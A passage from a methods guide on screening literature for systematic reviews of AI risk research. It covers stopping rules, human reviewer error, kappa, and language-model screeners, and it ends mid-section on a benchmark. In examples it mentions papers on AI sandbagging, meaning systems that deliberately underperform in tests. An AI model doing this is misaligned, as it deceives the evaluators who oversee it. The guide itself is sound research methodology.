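Boetje and van de Schoot (2024), in *The SAFE procedure*, combine several simple rules, so that one misleading sign is less likely to end the screening. Their procedure has four phases:

1. The screeners read a random sample, such as 1% of the records, and continue until they have found at least one relevant paper. The sample trains the model and gives a rough estimate of the number of relevant records in the pile.
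2. They read in ranked order, using a simple and fast model, until four conditions hold. They have found every paper on a list of key papers, read at least twice as many records as the estimated number of relevant ones, read at least 10% of the pile, and seen no relevant paper in the last 50 records.
3. They switch to a different kind of model, such as a neural network, which reorders the unread records. They continue until they have read another 50 irrelevant records in a row.
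4. Another screener checks the rejected records, starting with those that a model considers most likely to be relevant, and stops after 50 without a mistake.

Boetje and van de Schoot presented a draft to 26 information specialists, data scientists and users of screening software in January 2023. The group thought a minimum percentage combined with a run of 50 was "safe and reasonable". The numbers therefore come from expert opinion, not from measurements of recall. Boetje and van de Schoot call them arbitrary and ask each team to choose its own.

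With the suggested numbers, some of the conditions add little. Reading twice the estimated number of relevant records matters only if that estimate is more than 5% of the pile, because otherwise the 10% minimum is larger. In a search like Swab's, where about 0.2% of the records were relevant, ranked reading would end with the first run of 50 irrelevant records in a row after the team had read 10% of the pile and found its key papers.

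The key papers are also a weak check, because they tend to be well known. Well-known papers probably use the field's standard terms, which makes them easy for a model to rank highly. The experts at the meeting advised against training the model on key papers, because people asked to list them may favour their colleagues' work.

Switching to a second model has better support. In tests by Teijema and colleagues, switching after a run of 50 usually brought up relevant papers that the first model had ranked low. But screening with the second model also ends with a run of 50, and the same kind of plateau can occur again.

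Reviewers have used SAFE on AI risk papers, and some teams use only parts of it. The dementia care study *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening* required both a minimum share of records screened and a run of irrelevant records before stopping. A team that follows SAFE can describe exactly how it decided to stop, but the procedure doesn't estimate recall.

### The hypergeometric test

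Callaghan and Müller-Hansen proposed a statistical test for when to stop screening. At some point the team stops following the ranking and reads a random sample of the unread records. If many relevant papers were left, the sample would probably contain some of them. A sample with no relevant records therefore limits how many are likely to remain.

The calculation uses six quantities:

- *N* is the number of unread records when the sampling starts.
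- *r* is the number of relevant papers that the team has found by then.
- *K* is the unknown number of relevant papers among the unread records.
- *n* is the size of the random sample.
- *k* is the number of relevant papers in the sample.
- *t* is the target recall, such as 0.95.

After the sample, the team has found *r + k* of the *r + K* relevant papers in the pile:

recall = (r + k) ÷ (r + K)

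Rearranging this shows that recall is below the target whenever *K* is greater than (r + k)/t − r. Call the smallest whole number that meets this condition *K\**:

K\* = (r + k)/t − r, rounded down, plus 1

The test supposes that *K\** relevant papers really were left and asks how likely the sample would then be to contain *k* or fewer of them. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, gives the answer. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the probability is:

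p = sum, for i from 0 to k, of C(K\*, i) × C(N − K\*, n − i) ÷ C(N, n)

If *p* is below 0.05, the team rejects the hypothesis that its recall is below the target and stops screening. It does not need to repeat the calculation for larger values of *K*, because finding so few relevant papers in the sample would be even less likely if more were left.

For a clean sample, the formula is approximately:

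p ≈ (1 − n/N)^K\*

Each missed paper has a 1 − n/N chance of staying out of the sample, and *p* is the chance that all *K\** of them stay out.

If a team's recall is below 95% when the sampling begins, the test will wrongly let the team stop at most about 5% of the time. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen checked this with a million random samples in six scenarios, and the error rate stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 5%. The limit holds however good or bad the ranking is, though a poor ranking means more reading for the team.

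This describes how often the method fails, not the probability that one particular review has reached 95% recall. It also assumes that the sample is random and that screeners recognise a relevant paper when they read one. If a tired screener rejects the only relevant record in a sample, the sample will appear to contain none. The result also doesn't cover papers that the search missed.

Checking the result after every record is also a problem, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen concluded from their simulations that this matters little in practice, though they did not solve the problem mathematically.

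### An example with 43 relevant papers

Suppose a team has found 43 relevant papers and has 9,343 records left to read. It wants to be 95% confident that its recall is at least 95%.

The team must rule out having missed three or more papers. If it has missed two, its recall is 43/45, or 95.6%, which meets the 95% target, but if it has missed three, its recall is only 43/46, or 93.5%. The formula also gives three, because 43/0.95 − 43 is 2.26, which rounds down to 2, and adding 1 gives 3.

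For a clean sample, *p* is about (1 − n/9,343)³. This falls to 0.05 when the sample contains about 5,900 records, or 63% of the unread pile. At one record a minute, the sample would take one person about 98 hours.

If the sample contains a relevant paper, the team has to read more. It has now found 44 relevant papers and must show that fewer than four were in the unread pile before sampling. To do that, it has to expand the sample to about 7,000 records without finding a second relevant paper. Even a team that had already met its target can face this extra reading. If it had missed two papers, a sample of 5,900 records would contain at least one of them about 86% of the time.

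A lower target reduces the reading considerably:

| Target recall | Missed papers to rule out | Clean random sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 or more | about 5,900 |
| 90% | 5 or more | about 4,200 |
| 80% | 11 or more | about 2,200 |
| 50% | 44 or more | about 610 |

Finding no relevant papers in a random sample of 50 unscreened records is weak evidence here that few were missed. If three relevant papers remained, such a sample would include none of them about 98% of the time. At 95% confidence, the result is consistent with up to roughly 540 missed papers, in which case the 43 the team found would be only 7% of the total.

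The test needs so much reading because the team has found so few relevant papers. A review of AI safety in the broadest sense might have found 2,000 relevant papers and have 50,000 records unread. It would have to rule out having missed 106 or more papers, and a random sample of about 1,400 unread records would be enough if none were relevant.

### Why a run of 50 is different from a random sample

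The figure of 540 applies only to a random sample. Fifty irrelevant records read from the top of a ranking are not a random sample, so the calculation can't be used to estimate how many papers the reader has missed. The true number could be much lower or higher than that bound.

If the ranking works well, the next 50 records are the most likely of all the unread ones to be relevant. Finding no relevant papers among them is stronger evidence that few remain than finding none in a random sample of 50. But the model may have learned to recognise only one kind of relevant paper. The papers it has missed would then be near the bottom of the ranking, and the next 50 records would be less likely to contain one than 50 drawn at random. This could be happening in a review of AI deception that has found no papers on sandbagging. The screeners cannot tell from the 50 irrelevant records alone which case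 they are in.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen also tested a version of their method that uses ranked records. It treats the most recently read records as a random sample, tries every possible starting point for that sample, and takes the lowest value of *p*. This version is conservative as long as the records in the sample were at least as likely to be relevant as those still unread. They consider this assumption reasonable, and their simulations support it, but the mathematics does not guarantee it.

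### How the test performs

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen compared both versions with the simple rules on 21 finished reviews, 17 from medicine and four from computer science. They ran each review 100 times and aimed for 95% recall.

| Rule | Runs that missed 95% recall | Average work saved |
|---|---|---|
| Test with a random sample | 3.3% | 15% |
| Test with ranked records | 1.0% | 17% |
| 50 irrelevant records in a row | 39% | 41% |
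| Estimated total | 40% | most often none |

The simple rules therefore often fail even when a team is willing to miss 5% of the relevant papers. The run of 50 saves more than twice as much work as the test, partly by leaving relevant papers unread.

The number of relevant papers explains much of the variation between reviews. In a review of radiation therapy for cancer, the simulation reached 95% recall with 3,369 records unread, and the test had to rule out 13 or more missed papers. A random sample of about 690 unread records would do that if none were relevant. In a computer science review, the simulation had found 45 of 47 relevant papers with 5,029 records unread. Ruling out three or more missed papers there would take a random sample of about 3,200, again with none relevant.

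Repke's team made the broadest comparison, with 15 stopping rules and 81 sets of screening decisions. Only the hypergeometric test reliably met its recall target, and it stopped later than necessary. Another rule, which estimates the number of relevant records from the model's scores and adds a confidence interval, was usually safe, but it stopped too early in some simulations and never stopped in about half.

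Three features of the comparison limit what it shows about AI risk. Müller-Hansen, one of the test's two inventors, was on the team. The simulations followed the ranking throughout, so they appear to have tested the version without a separate random sample. Repke and colleagues also excluded many sets in which fewer than 1% of the records were relevant. On average, 5% of the records were relevant, far more than in Swab's AI ethics search.

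The simulation's rankings were better than most teams would have, because it tuned several models and regularly switched to whichever performed best on the records read so far. In early experiments with simpler models, the discovery curves showed no opportunity to stop screening early.

The evidence closest to AI risk research comes from horizon scanning, the search for early signs of new technologies. In *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence*, Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested the hypergeometric method on 12 health care scans and four sets of journal papers. The scans included news articles, funding calls and trial registry entries, which vary in form much as AI risk sources do.

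At the default setting, the method met the 95% recall target in every set. It saved 17% of the reading with the basic ranking and 20% with a ranking that also used a language model's judgements. Someone who knew when recall had reached 95% could have saved about 65%. Most of that potential saving was lost to the extra reading the method needed to confirm that it had met the target.

Buscar, the software for the test, has a bias setting that makes the calculation less cautious. Schmidt's team tried two looser values with the second ranking, and the savings rose to 27% and 32%. In a few runs, however, recall fell below the target, to as low as 93%. Buscar's developers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) warn that they have validated only the default setting.

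In one scan, on new uses for existing medicines, the model's ranking did no better than random order, because analysts had to look up facts about rare diseases that the records did not contain. Some AI risk sources may cause the same difficulty. For instance, the title of a system card rarely shows whether the document reports a test for deception.

### Minimum standards

*Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a stopping rule should do in a full systematic review. The rule should aim for a recall target that the user can choose, and give a reliable level of confidence that the team has reached it. It should not require any setting that users could choose well only if they already knew the results.

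Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row fails all of these requirements. Some cutoff would work for any given review, but a team could find it only by reading every record. Callaghan's team cites recall as low as 53% in the worst 5% of runs with this rule, and calls such a risk unacceptable in any review.

They also want researchers to test each rule with many datasets, ranking models, recall targets and confidence levels. At 95% confidence, a rule should stop too early in no more than 5% of trials. Reliability matters more than efficiency, so a team short of time should keep a reliable rule and lower its recall target or confidence level.

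The standards suit a test that two of the commentary's authors invented, but they are still hard to dispute for a review that claims to be exhaustive, since its readers need to know how much it may have missed. The case for them is weaker for a quick overview, where the team may stop for lack of money. Callaghan and colleagues accept that, but ask the team to estimate and report how much it probably missed.

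In 2024, official guidance offered little help in deciding when to stop screening. The Cochrane handbook described ranked screening but did not recommend stopping early. The Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of social policy, mentioned ranking in its search guidance only as a way to find relevant papers sooner. The PRISMA checklist asked for details of automation tools but not for the reasons for stopping. The EPPI Centre's *Stopping Criteria for Priority Screening*, written for users of its review software, says that there are "no hard and fast rules".

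Screening software often leaves users to decide when to stop. Of the major screening platforms that Repke and colleagues examined, only NACSOS had a built-in statistical stopping rule. Some of the others did not give users the information needed to calculate one elsewhere.

Stopping rules are also harder to apply to living reviews, which add records in batches. If a team has found fewer than 19 relevant papers, missing one brings its recall below 95%, so the hypergeometric test requires it to read 95% of the unread records. A monthly update on a narrow AI risk could easily contain fewer than 19 relevant papers, so testing each update separately would save almost no reading. The team could instead pool each update with the older records, but good recall on the older papers might then hide poor recall on the new ones. Callaghan's team lists how to apply stopping rules to batches as an open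 question.

### What published reviews report

Scotti, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, checked how review teams report these decisions. They examined 2,271 reviews that Cochrane, Campbell and the journal *Environmental Evidence* published between 2017 and 2024. Of these, 115 reported using machine learning for screening, and 96 used it to exclude records that nobody then read.

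Of those 96 reviews, 57 gave no stopping criterion. These included about 70% of the Cochrane reviews and 35% of the Campbell reviews in the set, but none from *Environmental Evidence*. Only seven of the 96 discussed the possible biases or limitations of excluding records automatically.

Among the 38 reviews that described a stopping criterion, 20 aimed for a certain recall and 13 used simple rules. Nine of those 13 excluded every record whose predicted probability of relevance fell below a fixed threshold. The thresholds ranged from 0.1% to 70%, and none of the nine gave evidence for its choice. Another four stopped when new relevant papers had become rare, and one stopped because of the time it had spent.

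Of the 115 reviews, 79 used a Cochrane classifier that recognises randomised trials, either alone or as part of a longer procedure. The classifier excludes records that probably do not describe a trial, and nobody reads down a ranked list. These figures therefore do not show that 57 teams stopped reading such a list without saying why. For many of the 57, the missing detail may be the classifier's cut-off. A similar tool would be of little use in AI risk research, where no single study design dominates.

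The audit may have missed some early stopping, because another 282 reviews used software with optional machine learning but did not report whether it was turned on. Cochrane and Campbell have stricter methods than most publishers, so reporting elsewhere is unlikely to be better. The audit contains no separate figures for AI risk reviews.

### Stopping for other reasons

A recall target counts every missed paper equally and ignores the effort needed to find it. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) instead weighs the effort of further reading against its expected benefit, and *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping once there is enough evidence to make a decision. Both approaches require a team to judge how much a missing paper would matter. That may be harder for AI risk than for a drug trial, because a statistician can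 calculate a trial's effect on a pooled estimate.

Strict stopping rules can also lead teams to search too narrowly. Callaghan and colleagues point out that a team facing too many records may narrow its query until it can read every result. Narrowing can lower search recall, as it did in Swab's AI ethics example. A broad search with a reliable stopping rule might lose fewer papers than a narrow search read in full, even if the rule misses a few.

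Teams can also use a ranking without stopping early. In 19 reviews in Scotti's audit, teams used machine learning to rank the records and then read them all. In seven of these reviews, two people judged every record. In the other 12, two people judged the records with the highest predicted relevance and only one judged the rest, which saved time.

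## How often human reviewers disagree and make mistakes

Human reviewers sometimes reject relevant studies, and two people who judge the same records often disagree. These errors and disagreements matter for screening software because ranking models learn from human decisions, and researchers usually test the software against them. Both uses treat the human decisions as correct.

### Errors in abstract screening

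Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, examined 25 medical reviews from one American research centre. Two reviewers had independently judged each of 139,467 records, and a record went on to full-text screening if either of them included it. Wang's team counted a reviewer's decision on an abstract as an error if it differed from the final list of included studies. By that definition, 10.76% of the decisions were wrong. The rate ranged from 5.8% in haematology to 21.1% in primary care.

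Most of these errors were harmless. Reviewers passed 18.07% of the records to full-text screening and eventually included 5.48%. A reviewer who keeps an unclear abstract to read the whole paper is being careful, but under this definition, that decision is an error if the paper turns out to be ineligible.

A study could reach the final list only if at least one of the two reviewers had included its abstract, so each study on the list accounts for at most one wrong exclusion in two decisions. Wrong exclusions therefore made up at most 2.74% of all decisions (half of 5.48%), so at least about three quarters of the errors were wrong inclusions.

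We can therefore infer almost nothing about recall from the 10.76% figure. It is consistent with each reviewer having missed none of the included studies or half of them. The figure is also easy to misread, and *Accuracy of study selection in systematic reviews*, a conference abstract of the same study, gives it as the rate of false exclusions alone. Wang's team also could not count studies that both reviewers had wrongly rejected, because nobody looked at those records again.

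*Updated Approach to Error Rates in Systematic Review Screening* applies Wang's method to newer data, including the SYNERGY collection, and reports false exclusions separately. The overall error rate was 3.5%, but the false exclusion rate was 10.9% (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 17.4%). These figures combine screening by people, by software and by both.

### One reviewer or two

In *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019) found four evaluations of how many relevant studies are missed when only one person screens them. Nine people had carried out 23 screenings. The median screening missed 5% of the relevant studies, with a range of 0% to 58%. Across all 23 screenings, 53 of 733 were missed, or 7%.

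The six experienced reviewers missed a median of 3%, and the three less experienced ones missed 13%. One of those three missed 11 of the 19 studies in a review, even though that evaluation had begun with a trial run on 50 records. With only nine reviewers, it is hard to separate the effect of experience from differences between individuals.

*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial that avoided this problem by recruiting far more people. The trial assigned 280 volunteers to screen 100 abstracts each, on either a drug or a public health topic. About 12 people judged each of the 2,000 abstracts. The correct answers came from two published systematic reviews.

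| | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies missed | 13.4% | 2.5% |
| Irrelevant records kept | 20.8% | 31.3% |

The second reviewer caught most of the relevant studies that the first had missed, but also kept more irrelevant records, which somebody had to read in full. In the earlier coverage example, the search retrieved 560 relevant studies. At these rates, one reviewer would keep about 485 of them and two would keep 546.

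*The accuracy of single- versus dual-reviewer abstract screening* (Gartlehner and Affengruber, 2020) found no significant effect of experience or subject knowledge in a preliminary analysis of the trial. Because 74% of the volunteers had rated their screening experience as good or very good, the trial provides little evidence about beginners. The topic seemed to matter more. Single reviewers missed 9% of the relevant studies on the drug topic, where only randomised trials were eligible, and 16% on the public health topic, where other designs were also eligible.

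AI risk research is more like the public health topic, since its studies vary in design and its terms are less settled. A single reviewer might therefore miss 16% or more. But the volunteers applied someone else's criteria after a training exercise, and a team that has written and discussed its own criteria may do better.

### Why two people miss the same papers

If two reviewers made errors independently, the chance that both missed a paper would be the product of their separate chances. For single reviewers in Gartlehner's study, that is 0.134 × 0.134, or 1.8%. The observed figure was 2.5%, about 40% higher, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 4.9%, so the difference could be due to chance.

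The irrelevant records give clearer evidence. If reviewers made mistakes independently, both members of a pair would reject 0.792 × 0.792, or 63%, of the irrelevant records. Both actually rejected 69% (interval 66% to 71%), so reviewers tended to mistakenly keep the same ones.

Errors coincide when some papers are harder to judge than others. Let *q* be the chance that one reviewer misses a particular paper. If the two reviewers do not influence each other, the chance that both miss it is *q*². Averaged over all the relevant papers, this gives:

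share missed by both = (average of q)² + variance of q

The variance is zero only if every paper is equally easy to miss. Suppose that, of 100 relevant papers, a reviewer has a 10% chance of missing each of 90 and a 44% chance of missing each of the other 10. One reviewer then misses 13.4 papers on average, as in the trial. Two reviewers both miss an average of 0.9 of the 90 easier papers and 1.9 of the 10 harder ones, or 2.8 in total. The 10 harder papers therefore account for about two thirds of those that both reviewers miss.

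Poorly written abstracts seem to be one cause of mistakes. In *Characteristics of studies falsely excluded during single-reviewer abstract screening*, Affengruber, Emprechtinger and colleagues (2026) analysed 924 decisions about 73 studies. They found that reviewers wrongly rejected 18.4% of abstracts that gave too little information about the study and 6.0% of those that gave enough. If two reviewers made mistakes independently, both would wrongly reject 3.4% and 0.4% of these abstracts, respectively. A paper with an uninformative abstract would thus be about three times as likely to be lost by one reviewer, and about nine times as likely to be lost by two.

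Titles can mislead a whole group of readers in the same way. In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, volunteers wrongly rejected four of the 109 studies that the reviews included. One of the four, from a review of quarantine, was titled "Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable", which doesn't mention quarantine.

Pairs of reviewers can lose many more papers than the trial suggests. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) describes an orthopaedic review in which pairs rejected 11 of 134 eligible publications, or 8%, because their titles and abstracts were uninformative. The orthopaedic team recovered all 11 from the reference lists of the studies it had included. This is only one review, and Affengruber's team rated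 its evidence as having a high risk of bias. Checking reference lists would work less well for AI risk, where the newest papers have had little time to be cited.

Two reviewers can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many relevant papers they both missed. Suppose one finds 40 relevant papers, the other finds 38, and 35 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 35 of the second's 38 papers, which suggests a recall of about 92%, so the estimated total is 40 ÷ (35/38), or about 43.4. Together they found 43, so they both missed an estimated 0.4 papers. *Identification of randomized controlled trials in systematic reviews* (Edwards et al., 2002) used an estimate of this kind. The calculation assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, so the estimate is too low when both overlook the same hard papers.

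### Cohen's kappa

Review teams often report how well their screeners agree. The simplest measure is the share of records on which they made the same decision, but this is misleading when few records are relevant. If two reviewers screen the same 1,000 records and each includes 20, with 10 in common, they agree on 98% of the records even though each excluded half of those the other included.

| | Second reviewer includes | Second reviewer excludes | Total |
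|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer includes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First reviewer excludes | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers agree on 980 of the 1,000 records, or 98%, but each rejected half the papers the other chose. Nearly all the agreement is on records both rejected. If they had chosen no papers in common, they would still have agreed on 96% of the records.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

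kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If both reviewers included 2% of the records at random, they would both include a given record with probability 0.02 × 0.02 and both exclude it with probability 0.98 × 0.98, so their expected agreement would be 0.9608. With an observed agreement of 0.98, kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. Under the labels Edwards's team used, this is "moderate" agreement, and anything above 0.8 is "almost perfect".

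Kappa also depends on the proportion of records that are relevant. If each reviewer had included 500 of the 1,000 records, with 490 in common, they would still have agreed on 98% of them, but kappa would have been 0.96. A low kappa in a search with few relevant records may therefore reflect only a handful of disputed papers. A high kappa does not show that the reviewers are right, because two people or two language models can agree while overlooking the same papers.

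Agreement in real reviews varies widely. *Machine learning to optimize literature screening in medical guideline development* (Harmsen, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 searches for Dutch medical guidelines, with two clinicians screening each one. Their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.50 and ranged from −0.01 (no better than chance) to 0.87.

### Slips and disagreements about the criteria

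Some disagreements are slips, such as when a tired reviewer overlooks the sentence that makes a paper relevant or clicks the wrong button. A third reviewer can usually settle these by reading the abstract again, because all three agree on what belongs in the review.

Other disagreements are about what the criteria mean. Suppose a review covers deception by AI systems and a paper reports that a chatbot invents references. One reviewer may include the paper because users are misled, while another excludes it because nothing suggests that the model was pursuing a goal. A third reviewer can cast the deciding vote, but the criterion remains unclear, and the next such paper will cause the same dispute. The team has to rewrite the criterion and recheck the records it has already judged, including those on which both reviewers happened to agree.

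Vague questions seem to make such disputes more likely. Waffenschmidt's team noted that, in one evaluation covering three reviews, reviewers did best on the review with the narrowest question, which covered one population, one intervention and one pathogen. The experienced reviewer missed none of its 18 studies, and the less experienced reviewer missed three. AI risk questions are rarely that narrow, and screeners have disagreed about whether papers concern existential risk.

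In the study by Harmsen's team, guideline specialists rejected 166 of the clinicians' 339 selections (49%). The team asked the specialists why clinicians had chosen papers that broke the criteria. They said that clinicians found the papers interesting, did not dare exclude them, or did not know the exact criteria. Clearer criteria would fix only the last of these problems.

A third reviewer who settles disagreements can also lower recall. If a paper goes forward whenever either of two independent reviewers includes it, Gartlehner's rates imply a recall of 98.2%. If an equally accurate third person decides each disputed case, that person rejects 13.4% of the relevant papers in dispute, and recall falls to 95.1%. The loss can be larger in practice. In *Crowdsourcing citation-screening in a mixed-studies systematic review*, each of the 50 eligible studies had been marked as possibly relevant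 or uncertain by at least one volunteer. The volunteer who resolved the unclear cases then rejected eight of them, which reduced recall to 84%. Reviewers can instead send disputed records to full-text screening, which takes more reading but also helps when the abstract lacks the necessary information.

Teams can save some of the second reviewer's time by recording why they exclude each paper. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* tests when one person's rejection is enough. Accepting every rejection by a single reviewer lost 8.4% of the relevant papers. Accepting only those with at least two reasons for exclusion lost 1.2%, and requiring three lost 0.5%. A reviewer who misreads one criterion is unlikely to misread two more in the same abstract.

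### How wrong labels affect the ranking

Wrong labels can cause further errors in active learning because the model trains on them. Harmsen's team simulated screening the same searches with an early version of ASReview, using three sets of labels. Average work saved at 95% recall was 50% with the clinicians' labels, 69% after the specialists corrected them, and 76% with labels based on the studies the guidelines finally included.

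These figures probably exaggerate the effect on the papers that matter. Each simulation had to find every paper with a positive label, so the clinicians' version also had to find the papers they had included by mistake. Most of their mistakes were of this kind. The results do not show how much later the truly relevant papers would have come up.

*FAST²* (Yu and Menzies, 2017) also simulated wrong exclusions. It replayed four software engineering reviews with simulated reviewers who recognised only 70% of the relevant papers they read, and only 70% of the papers they selected were relevant. It compared four approaches: leaving errors uncorrected, having two people judge each record and a third settle disputes, rechecking suspect labels once after screening had stopped, and rechecking doubtful labels after every 50 records. The table gives the range of medians across the four reviews.

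| Reviewers | Correction | Final recall | Judgements made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None | 91% to 98% | 500 to 1,180 |
| 70% recall | None | 66% to 70% | 660 to 1,640 |
| 70% recall | Third reviewer settles disputes | 73% to 77% | 1,208 to 3,193 |
| 70% recall | One recheck after screening stops | 65% to 87% | 660 to 1,910 |
| 70% recall | Rechecks after every 50 records | 81% to 90% | 897 to 2,531 |

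Without correction, final recall was close to the reviewers' own 70%, so the ranking must have shown them nearly all the relevant papers despite its faulty training data. Most of the missed papers were therefore ones the reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. Their errors also added a lot of reading.

Rechecking the labels that the model rated most doubtful after every 50 records gave the highest recall in three of the four reviews. The single recheck used a different stopping rule, the knee method, so its results are not strictly comparable. *Addressing the challenges of reconstructing systematic reviews datasets* presents a similar filter. Such methods should work well for slips, where a reviewer rejects a paper that closely resembles the accepted ones. They are less likely to catch an unusual paper that was wrongly rejected, because the model also rates it as irrelevant.

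The errors in Yu and Menzies's simulations were random and spread over the whole screening. One wrong exclusion near the start could be worse if the rejected paper is the first of its kind. In the earlier sandbagging example, correctly accepting the first paper raised the second paper's score from 1/40 to about 1/10. Wrongly rejecting the first paper would have lowered that score to about 1/70, because the word "sandbagging" would count against every paper that contains it until a reviewer accepted one.

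Neither Harmsen's team nor Yu and Menzies tested this case, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *Finding Better Active Learners for Faster Literature Reviews* (2016) compares 32 versions of active learning. Four could do worse than reading the records in their original order, and all four started training immediately, always showed the highest-ranked record and soon stopped correcting the model. That suggests early labels can have a lasting effect. But when Byrne and colleagues varied the starting paper in a review of software faults, the hardest paper to find came up at almost the same point each time. A single label probably matters little when many similar papers follow it, but more when it concerns a small, separate group.

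Stopping rules cannot correct for relevant papers that a reviewer has read and rejected. If a ranking shows one reviewer 95% of the relevant papers, and the reviewer rejects 13.4% of them, the review's actual screening recall is 82%.

### Whether machines need only match people

Wang's team concluded that an automated tool may be good enough if its error rate is similar to a human reviewer's. Readers already trust reviews screened by people, who make mistakes, so a tool that makes no more mistakes than people do should produce a review that is no worse, at lower cost. The team suggests that such a tool could replace one of the two reviewers.

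The argument is right that a tool need not be perfect, since no human team is, but its conclusion depends on which errors are counted. By Wang's measure, a program that rejected every record would have had an error rate of 5.48%, about half the human rate. The comparison should use recall, the share of relevant studies found, and specify whether the human standard is a single reviewer or a pair. A tool that misses 10% of relevant studies misses fewer than Gartlehner's single reviewers did but four times as many as the pairs.

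Two screeners with the same recall can also miss very different papers. Suppose that 10 of 100 relevant papers are about sandbagging. A person who misses 10% of the papers through scattered slips would miss about one of those ten. A model that does not connect sandbagging with deception could miss all ten and no others. Both have a recall of 90%, but the model's version of the review would have no papers on sandbagging. A second person would probably catch most of the first person's slips, while running the same model again would probably repeat its error.

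People can make consistent errors too. Someone who misunderstands a criterion repeats the mistake throughout the screening, and many readers misjudge the same uninformative abstracts. A model's consistent error can be easier to fix, because a team that discovers it can correct the instructions and screen every record again. But someone has to notice the error first, and average recall can be high despite it.

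Tests that compare a tool with human decisions cannot show that the tool is better than the people who made those decisions. If a pair of reviewers found 975 of 1,000 relevant papers and a tool found all 1,000, the tool would appear to have wrongly included 25 papers, unless somebody checked the disputed papers again.

A machine is more useful as a second reviewer if it makes mistakes on different records than humans do. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, a small test with 160 abstracts, an AI tool wrongly rejected 12 papers that the human reviewers had included. The human reviewers had agreed on ten of those from the start, so people would have caught most of the tool's omissions. The test does not show how many human omissions the tool would have caught. *Detecting false exclusions in single reviewer literature screening* (2026) is a protocol for a study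 comparing how well several AI tools catch such omissions.

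## Language models as screeners

A language-model screener classifies each record as include or exclude, instead of ranking records for a person to judge. Software gives a large language model the inclusion criteria and the record's title and abstract, and the model returns a decision, usually with a short reason. Published test results vary widely. Some medical studies report that the screeners found every relevant paper, but in a large software engineering benchmark the average model missed about half.

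### Criteria instead of examples

A language model can screen papers using the written criteria and what it learned in training, whereas a ranking model depends on papers that people have already judged. If the criteria mention AI systems that deliberately underperform in tests, a language model could accept a paper on sandbagging before anyone has labelled one. This would help when an emerging AI risk has only a handful of known papers.

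The model also judges each record independently, so a living review could screen a new record on the day it appears. The team needs no stopping rule because the model judges every record. However, a plain yes or no gives the team less control than a ranked list, where people can find more papers by reading further. Some teams ask the model for a probability instead, which lets them set their own cutoff. Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, found that models seldom answer 0.5 but fairly often answer 0.3 or 0.7. They suggest that people check the records nearest 0.5 first.

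The model's reasons can show a team how the model has misinterpreted a criterion, but they do not always match its decision. In one of Mäntylä's reviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes explained a paper correctly and then made the wrong decision. The likely cause was the negation in the exclusion criterion "The task studied is not a software development task."

### Common set-ups

In the simplest set-up, one model gives an overall verdict on each record. Alternatively, the model can judge each criterion separately, and ordinary code can combine the answers. For example, the code might accept a paper that meets every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. The team can then see which criterion ruled a paper out. Mäntylä's team recommends this approach because models sometimes combine the criteria incorrectly. In a review where meeting either of two criteria was enough, the models sometimes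 rejected papers that met only one.

The drawback is that errors add up. If a relevant paper must pass five criteria, and the model judges each correctly 95% of the time, the paper passes all five only 77% of the time. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026), the average recall of eight models fell slightly, from 41% to 38%, when code combined their verdicts on the separate criteria. The models still judged all the criteria in one answer, so the test does not show whether a separate request for each criterion would work better.

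A much larger loss occurred in a review of the costs of pancreatic cancer. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026) used a language-model feature that finds passages in full texts. They counted a paper as included only if the feature found information on all five parts of the review question. Under this rule, 17 of 85 papers were included, while the original human team had included 61. The feature was not designed for screening, so the result is better evidence about the rule than about language models.

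A third set-up uses two models and sends the records they disagree about to a person. A fourth uses a model as the second reviewer alongside a human. In Gartlehner's trial, single reviewers missed 13.4% of the relevant papers. If a model with 90% recall rechecked every rejection, and its errors were independent of the reviewer's, the two together would miss only 1.3%. Even a model with 50% recall would reduce the loss to 6.7%, although someone would also have to reconsider every irrelevant record the model marked to keep. In practice the errors overlap, so the benefit is smaller.

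### The SESR-Eval benchmark

SESR-Eval contains 34,528 screening decisions from 24 published software engineering reviews. The original reviewers accepted 4,197 of the records, or 12%. In October 2026, Huotala's team compared eight newer models with seven that it had tested about 18 months earlier. Running all eight on every record would have cost about $6,500, so the team ran only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus on the full set. It tested all eight on a sample of 1,726 records that gave small reviews extra weight. In that sample, 21% of the records were relevant.

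The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which summarises all four kinds of decision in one number:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

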